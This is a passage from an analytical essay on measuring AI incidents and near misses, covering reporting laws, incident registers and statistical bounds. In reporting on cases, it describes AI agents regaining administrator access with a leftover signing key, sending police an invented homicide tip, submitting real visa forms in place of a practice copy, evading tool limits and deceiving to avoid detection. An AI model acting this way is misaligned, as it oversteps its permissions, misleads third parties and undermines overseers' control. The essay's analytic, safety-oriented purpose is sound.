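Other accounts focus more on containment. OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. Its preliminary experiments suggest that the instructions and software used in its products can make such behaviour more than 100 times rarer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's case to a configuration error, not "a model deciding to break out". Some readers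 of Cotra's assessment asked why OpenAI hadn't run the tests on machines with no connection to anything else.

These views conflict less than they seem to. Cotra mostly describes *a*, what the agents were inclined to attempt, and the others mostly describe *b*, what their surroundings allowed. Neither Cotra nor the others give a conditional probability. Reaching the halfway point of a path doesn't show how hard the second half is. If five steps remain and each has a 90% chance of happening once the previous one has, the chance of reaching the end is 59%, but if each has a 10% chance, it is one in 100,000.

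A developer who wanted to turn Cotra's judgement into a probability would first have to define a recognisable outcome, such as agents keeping hidden access to a company's systems for a month while staff try to remove it. The developer could then give agents administrator rights on an isolated copy of those systems, carry out the usual clean-up and count how often the agents keep their access. This may be worth testing because at OpenAI, on 19 July, agents running on a different model found a signing key that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

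The containment view also needs to be tested by measurement, because the position on 7 July was already roughly that the isolation had been weak and was now fixed. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research environment regularly. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the rule of three would put the chance of a breakout below 1% per attempt. If hidden access then survived the clean-up in 10% of trials, the chance of a breakout that left hidden access would be below one in 1,000 per attempt. OpenAI would have to repeat both measurements for each more capable model.

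## How complete the record of AI near misses is

The public learned of the 2026 incidents mainly because AI companies, victims and government testers chose to disclose them. Several jurisdictions already had incident reporting rules, but *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that these rules didn't bring the cases to light. Published cases can show how agents misbehave, but an analyst needs a more complete register to estimate how often they do.

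### What a register must hold

Suppose the company with the ungated databases recorded six near misses last year and twelve this year. If its agents made 10,000 runs with deletion rights last year and 50,000 this year, the rate fell from 6 to 2.4 per 10,000 runs. Without the number of runs, the danger would seem to have doubled. The comparison also requires that the company define a near miss the same way in both years.

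The register must also explain why each event stopped short of catastrophe, because the conditional catastrophe probability depends on it. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out tasks on randomly selected web pages when it sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of a real unsolved homicide. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the tip entered police records but the email announcing it went to spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to the department, nobody passed the tip on for investigation. Apparently, a spam filter stopped it. If that filter would have let half of such tips through, the event came much closer to misleading a murder investigation than an entry of "no harm" would suggest.

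Another Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, counts 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. If officials always reject incomplete forms, that barrier was strong, but if they simply hadn't reached these ones yet, only the delay had kept the applications from being processed.

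### Rules that start from harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of incident. The first is a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and the second is theft, alteration or unauthorised access involving a model's weights that does the same. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

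Only the last of these can occur without anyone being harmed, and its threshold is high. According to GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the state's reporting threshold. A register built from compulsory SB 53 reports would therefore omit the best-documented precursor of the year. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents as one of California's remaining tasks.

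The EU's AI Act also defines a serious incident by its results: death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. OpenAI notified EU authorities about Hugging Face, but GovAI notes that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

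New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Faster reports don't help analysts if companies disagree about what to report. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that no standards exist for AI incidents and that the act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They add that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often can't observe incidents. The exposure for those models is also unknown.

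### The federal definition of a near miss

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the police tip and the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) Days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

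The agencies define a control incident as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, so the federal definition covers much that SB 53 leaves out. A control near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

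This is an improvement for learning from precursors, but two companies could apply it to the same logs and get very different counts. The federal definition has no numerical threshold like the one in a million that the NRC uses for nuclear precursors. NIST, NSA and CISA ask each organisation to set its own severity scores, and leave common scores to future work.

The word "uninstructed" also excludes some deletions from the count. If an attacker hides an instruction in a support ticket and the agent obeys it, the agencies don't treat the attack as the primary cause of a control incident. That makes sense for studying what agents do without being told to. But the database company would lose the same table whether or not an attacker was involved, so it can't use a count of control incidents as a count of dangerous deletions.

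The categories have already changed once, in October. NIST's earlier working definitions separated attacks on AI systems from harm caused by the systems' misuse or malfunction, so anyone combining reports from before and after the change would have to reclassify the old ones. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and information sharing among areas for future work.

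### What GovAI would change

The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations would extend compulsory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would cover most of the 2026 cases, which happened before or outside ordinary deployment. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, and more reliable ways to identify which agent did what.

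The fifth recommendation is to specify what data developers must preserve. Estimating a rate requires data from runs in which nothing happened, since those make up most of the exposure. Those data also let investigators check whether anyone overlooked a warning. In a follow-up letter, the office of U.S. Representative Casar asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected network logs from its misconfigured security tests, and who was responsible for reviewing them.

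The last two recommendations are to test "safe harbor" arrangements that encourage early, candid reports, and to make developers fix failures and share what they learned. Hoefer explains that companies may need protection because a good report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is exactly what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Safe harbor could therefore increase the share of near misses that reach the register, though it might also make some penalties harder to impose.

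### How the known cases came to light

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. METR gathered them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR (2026), the cases came from the reports that companies publish with new models, from private company reports and from cheating on METR's own tests.

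METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its scope, and for deception, meaning what it did to avoid detection. Of the 44 cases, 25 (57%) involved both. These are only the cases people found, and successful deception makes a case harder to find. If cases with both features were half as likely to be found as the others, their true share would be 50 out of 69, or 72%.

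The collection is useful for learning what agents may attempt, but it can't be used to calculate a rate, because the cases come from sources with very different exposure and nobody knows how many runs produced them. It also omits near misses caused by honest mistakes, which the database company would care about. METR would have no reason to include an agent that confused two table names, for example, because that agent would not have knowingly acted against its user's intention.

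Anthropic's October report on unintended actions also describes Claude models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the impact of the cases "identified to date" to be minimal. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason, but without this information an outsider can't work out how close each case came to something worse.

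In another search, Anthropic looked specifically for near misses in recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had made use of "various" errors in the set-up of test environments. None of these errors led to a compromise of outside systems. An analyst would want to know how many errors there were, in how many runs models used them, and what prevented a compromise each time.

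OpenAI began publishing cases under a voluntary framework in September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. That count doesn't measure how often the models failed, because it includes only the cases OpenAI published. METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically. It also wants outside researchers to be able to search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Such a search could show how often these incidents occur, because the researchers would know how many episodes they had searched.

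### Putting limits on what is missing

An incomplete register can still narrow the range of possible rates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) recommends using bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which allow the missing data to take any possible value instead of assuming that they resemble the recorded data.

Suppose the database company made 10,000 runs with deletion rights. It kept and checked the logs of 9,500 and found 19 near misses, but deleted the other 500 logs. If none of those 500 runs contained a near miss, the rate is 19/10,000, or 0.19%. If all of them did, it is 519/10,000, or 5.19%. As with the halted runs whose outcomes nobody knew, the gap between the limits equals the unseen share, which is 5% here. Keeping 400 of the deleted logs would have reduced the gap to 1%.

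A public register usually has no list of unchecked runs. An analyst can instead assume that up to a fraction *ρ* of near misses went unreported. If the register holds *r* reports, the true number lies between

*r* and *r* / (1 − *ρ*)

With 40 reports, the limit is 200 if *ρ* = 80% and 4,000 if *ρ* = 99%. The analyst can't determine the right value of *ρ* from the reports, but has to state one to do the calculation.

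Srivastava and Sah mainly want to know whether more automation brings more harm, and the limits on a comparison must be wider than those on a single rate. Suppose the register holds 40 near misses per 10,000 runs without human approval and 10 per 10,000 with it. If up to 75% went unreported in each group, the true rates are 40 to 160 and 10 to 40, so approval might divide the rate by 16 or make no difference. Even if every near miss were reported, people might have switched approval off for riskier tasks. By a formula that Srivastava and Sah cite, such a hidden difference would have to raise both the chance of running without approval and the chance of a near miss about 7.5-fold to explain the whole fourfold gap.

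Under-reporting matters most when there has been no catastrophe. Suppose a register contains every catastrophe but only a fifth of the near misses. The near-miss rate is then five times too low, and the share of near misses that end in catastrophe is five times too high. Multiplying the two still gives the right catastrophe rate, because the errors cancel. Before the first catastrophe, that share has to be estimated from another source, such as the database company's drills, which gave 1 in 4,000. Under-reporting doesn't raise this estimate, so the error in the near-miss rate remains. Twenty recorded deletion commands a year would imply a 0.5% annual risk, but if the company had recorded only a fifth of the commands, the risk would be 2.5%.

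Two independent searches can help estimate how many near misses are missing from the record. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 near misses in a set of logs, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If that reviewer finds 40% of all near misses, the total is about 20/0.4 = 50. The two lists together contain 38 different near misses, so about 12 are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. The method underestimates the total if both reviewers notice the same obvious cases and miss the same subtle ones, which is likely if both are copies of one AI model. A reviewer who reads network logs and another who reads the agents' reasoning would make a better pair.

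### Why the count can rise

oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* summarises a study that reviewed more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 incidents related to scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own aims. Credible incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while online discussion of scheming rose 1.7-fold. If people also became 1.7 times as likely to post an incident they had seen, incidents themselves rose 2.9-fold. If the use of agents doubled as well, the rate per run rose only 1.4-fold. These two adjustments are guesses, but without measurements of reporting and exposure, an analyst can't exclude them.

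Better detection can also add old events to a new count. A chart by date of discovery would show the January intrusion described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) in August, because the first scan missed it. Delays in detection also make counts for recent months too low. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip. If half of all incidents took longer than that to find, a count made in early December would include at most half of those since late September.

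The choice of unit to count can also create an apparent jump in near misses. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one visa application to May and 19 to August. That is a 19-fold increase, but the August applications may all be repetitions of one faulty task, like Opus 4.7's four attacks on the same company.

A count of near misses can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. While access is off, its models will have few chances to submit real forms, however strong their tendency to do so.

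A developer can tell whether near misses have become more common or just easier to detect by running the same detector on old and new logs. Suppose last year's scanner found five near misses in 10,000 runs, and this year a new scanner found 20 in another 10,000. If the new scanner finds 16 in last year's logs, the rate rose by a quarter, not fourfold. This comparison requires the old logs, which is another reason to preserve them.

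### Judging a lucky escape

People also have to recognise a near miss before they can report it. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people do this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked participants, including NASA staff, to assess a manager of an unmanned space mission who had skipped a review and left a possible design flaw uninvestigated. In one version of the story, the mission succeeded. In another, the flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be well aligned with the sun. In a third, the alignment was unlucky and the mission failed.

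The manager made the same decisions each time, but participants rated the manager about as highly after the lucky escape as after the trouble-free success, and lower after the failure. They were judging the outcome, even though the escape had revealed the same flaw as the failure.

In another experiment, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive, even though all participants were told the same probability of damage. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the near misses had made that probability feel less dangerous.

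It can be reasonable to lower an estimate of risk somewhat after safe trips. Suppose engineers estimate the chance of damage at 40%, from evidence equivalent to ten earlier trials. Three more safe trips should lower the estimate to 4/13, or about 31%. But if the 40% already takes those three trips into account, the engineers should not lower it further, because that would count the same evidence twice.

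How people describe a near miss can reverse the effect. In later experiments on hurricanes and oil drilling, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin (2012) found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this and encouraged precautions. For example, "The agent deleted a temporary table" describes a disaster that did not happen. If the agent chose its target loosely, the same event can be described as a disaster that almost happened, as in "The agent could have deleted the customer table with the same command."

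Under-reporting can be worse than a uniform loss of data. Lucky escapes look like successes, so staff may be least likely to report the events with the weakest remaining barriers to catastrophe. An analyst who assumed that unreported near misses resembled reported ones would then underestimate both the number of near misses and the probability that such an event becomes a catastrophe.

### Aviation's confidential reports

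In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 in response to such failures. Pilots, controllers and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone and removes their names before sharing the reports. The aviation regulator also waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, and NASA can alert airlines and airports to a hazard before it causes an accident.

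These protections address the legal risk that Hoefer describes, but they don't show how often errors happen. NASA cautions that a count of voluntary reports gives only the minimum number of such events. Reports of one error may double because pilots make it more often, because there are more flights, or because more pilots know about the waiver. Pilots also have more reason to report errors that could bring a penalty, so those errors may be overrepresented. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the policy goal, the enforcement of reporting and the anonymity of reporters as separate design choices, and a system that encourages candour can be bad at measuring how often incidents happen.

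Flight data recorders also cover uneventful flights, so they give airlines the denominator that pilots' reports lack. If 20 of 10,000 recorded approaches were dangerously steep, the rate is 0.2%, whether or not any pilot filed a report. Airlines can then use the pilots' reports to learn why those approaches went wrong.

AI developers could combine the two in the same way. Agent transcripts can supply the exposure and many of the events, and confidential staff reports can add what no transcript contains, such as an alert that somebody dismissed. Srivastava and Sah recommend that AI reports also record the level of automation at the time of the failure. For the database company, that would mean recording for each run whether approval was on, including the runs in which the agent deleted nothing.
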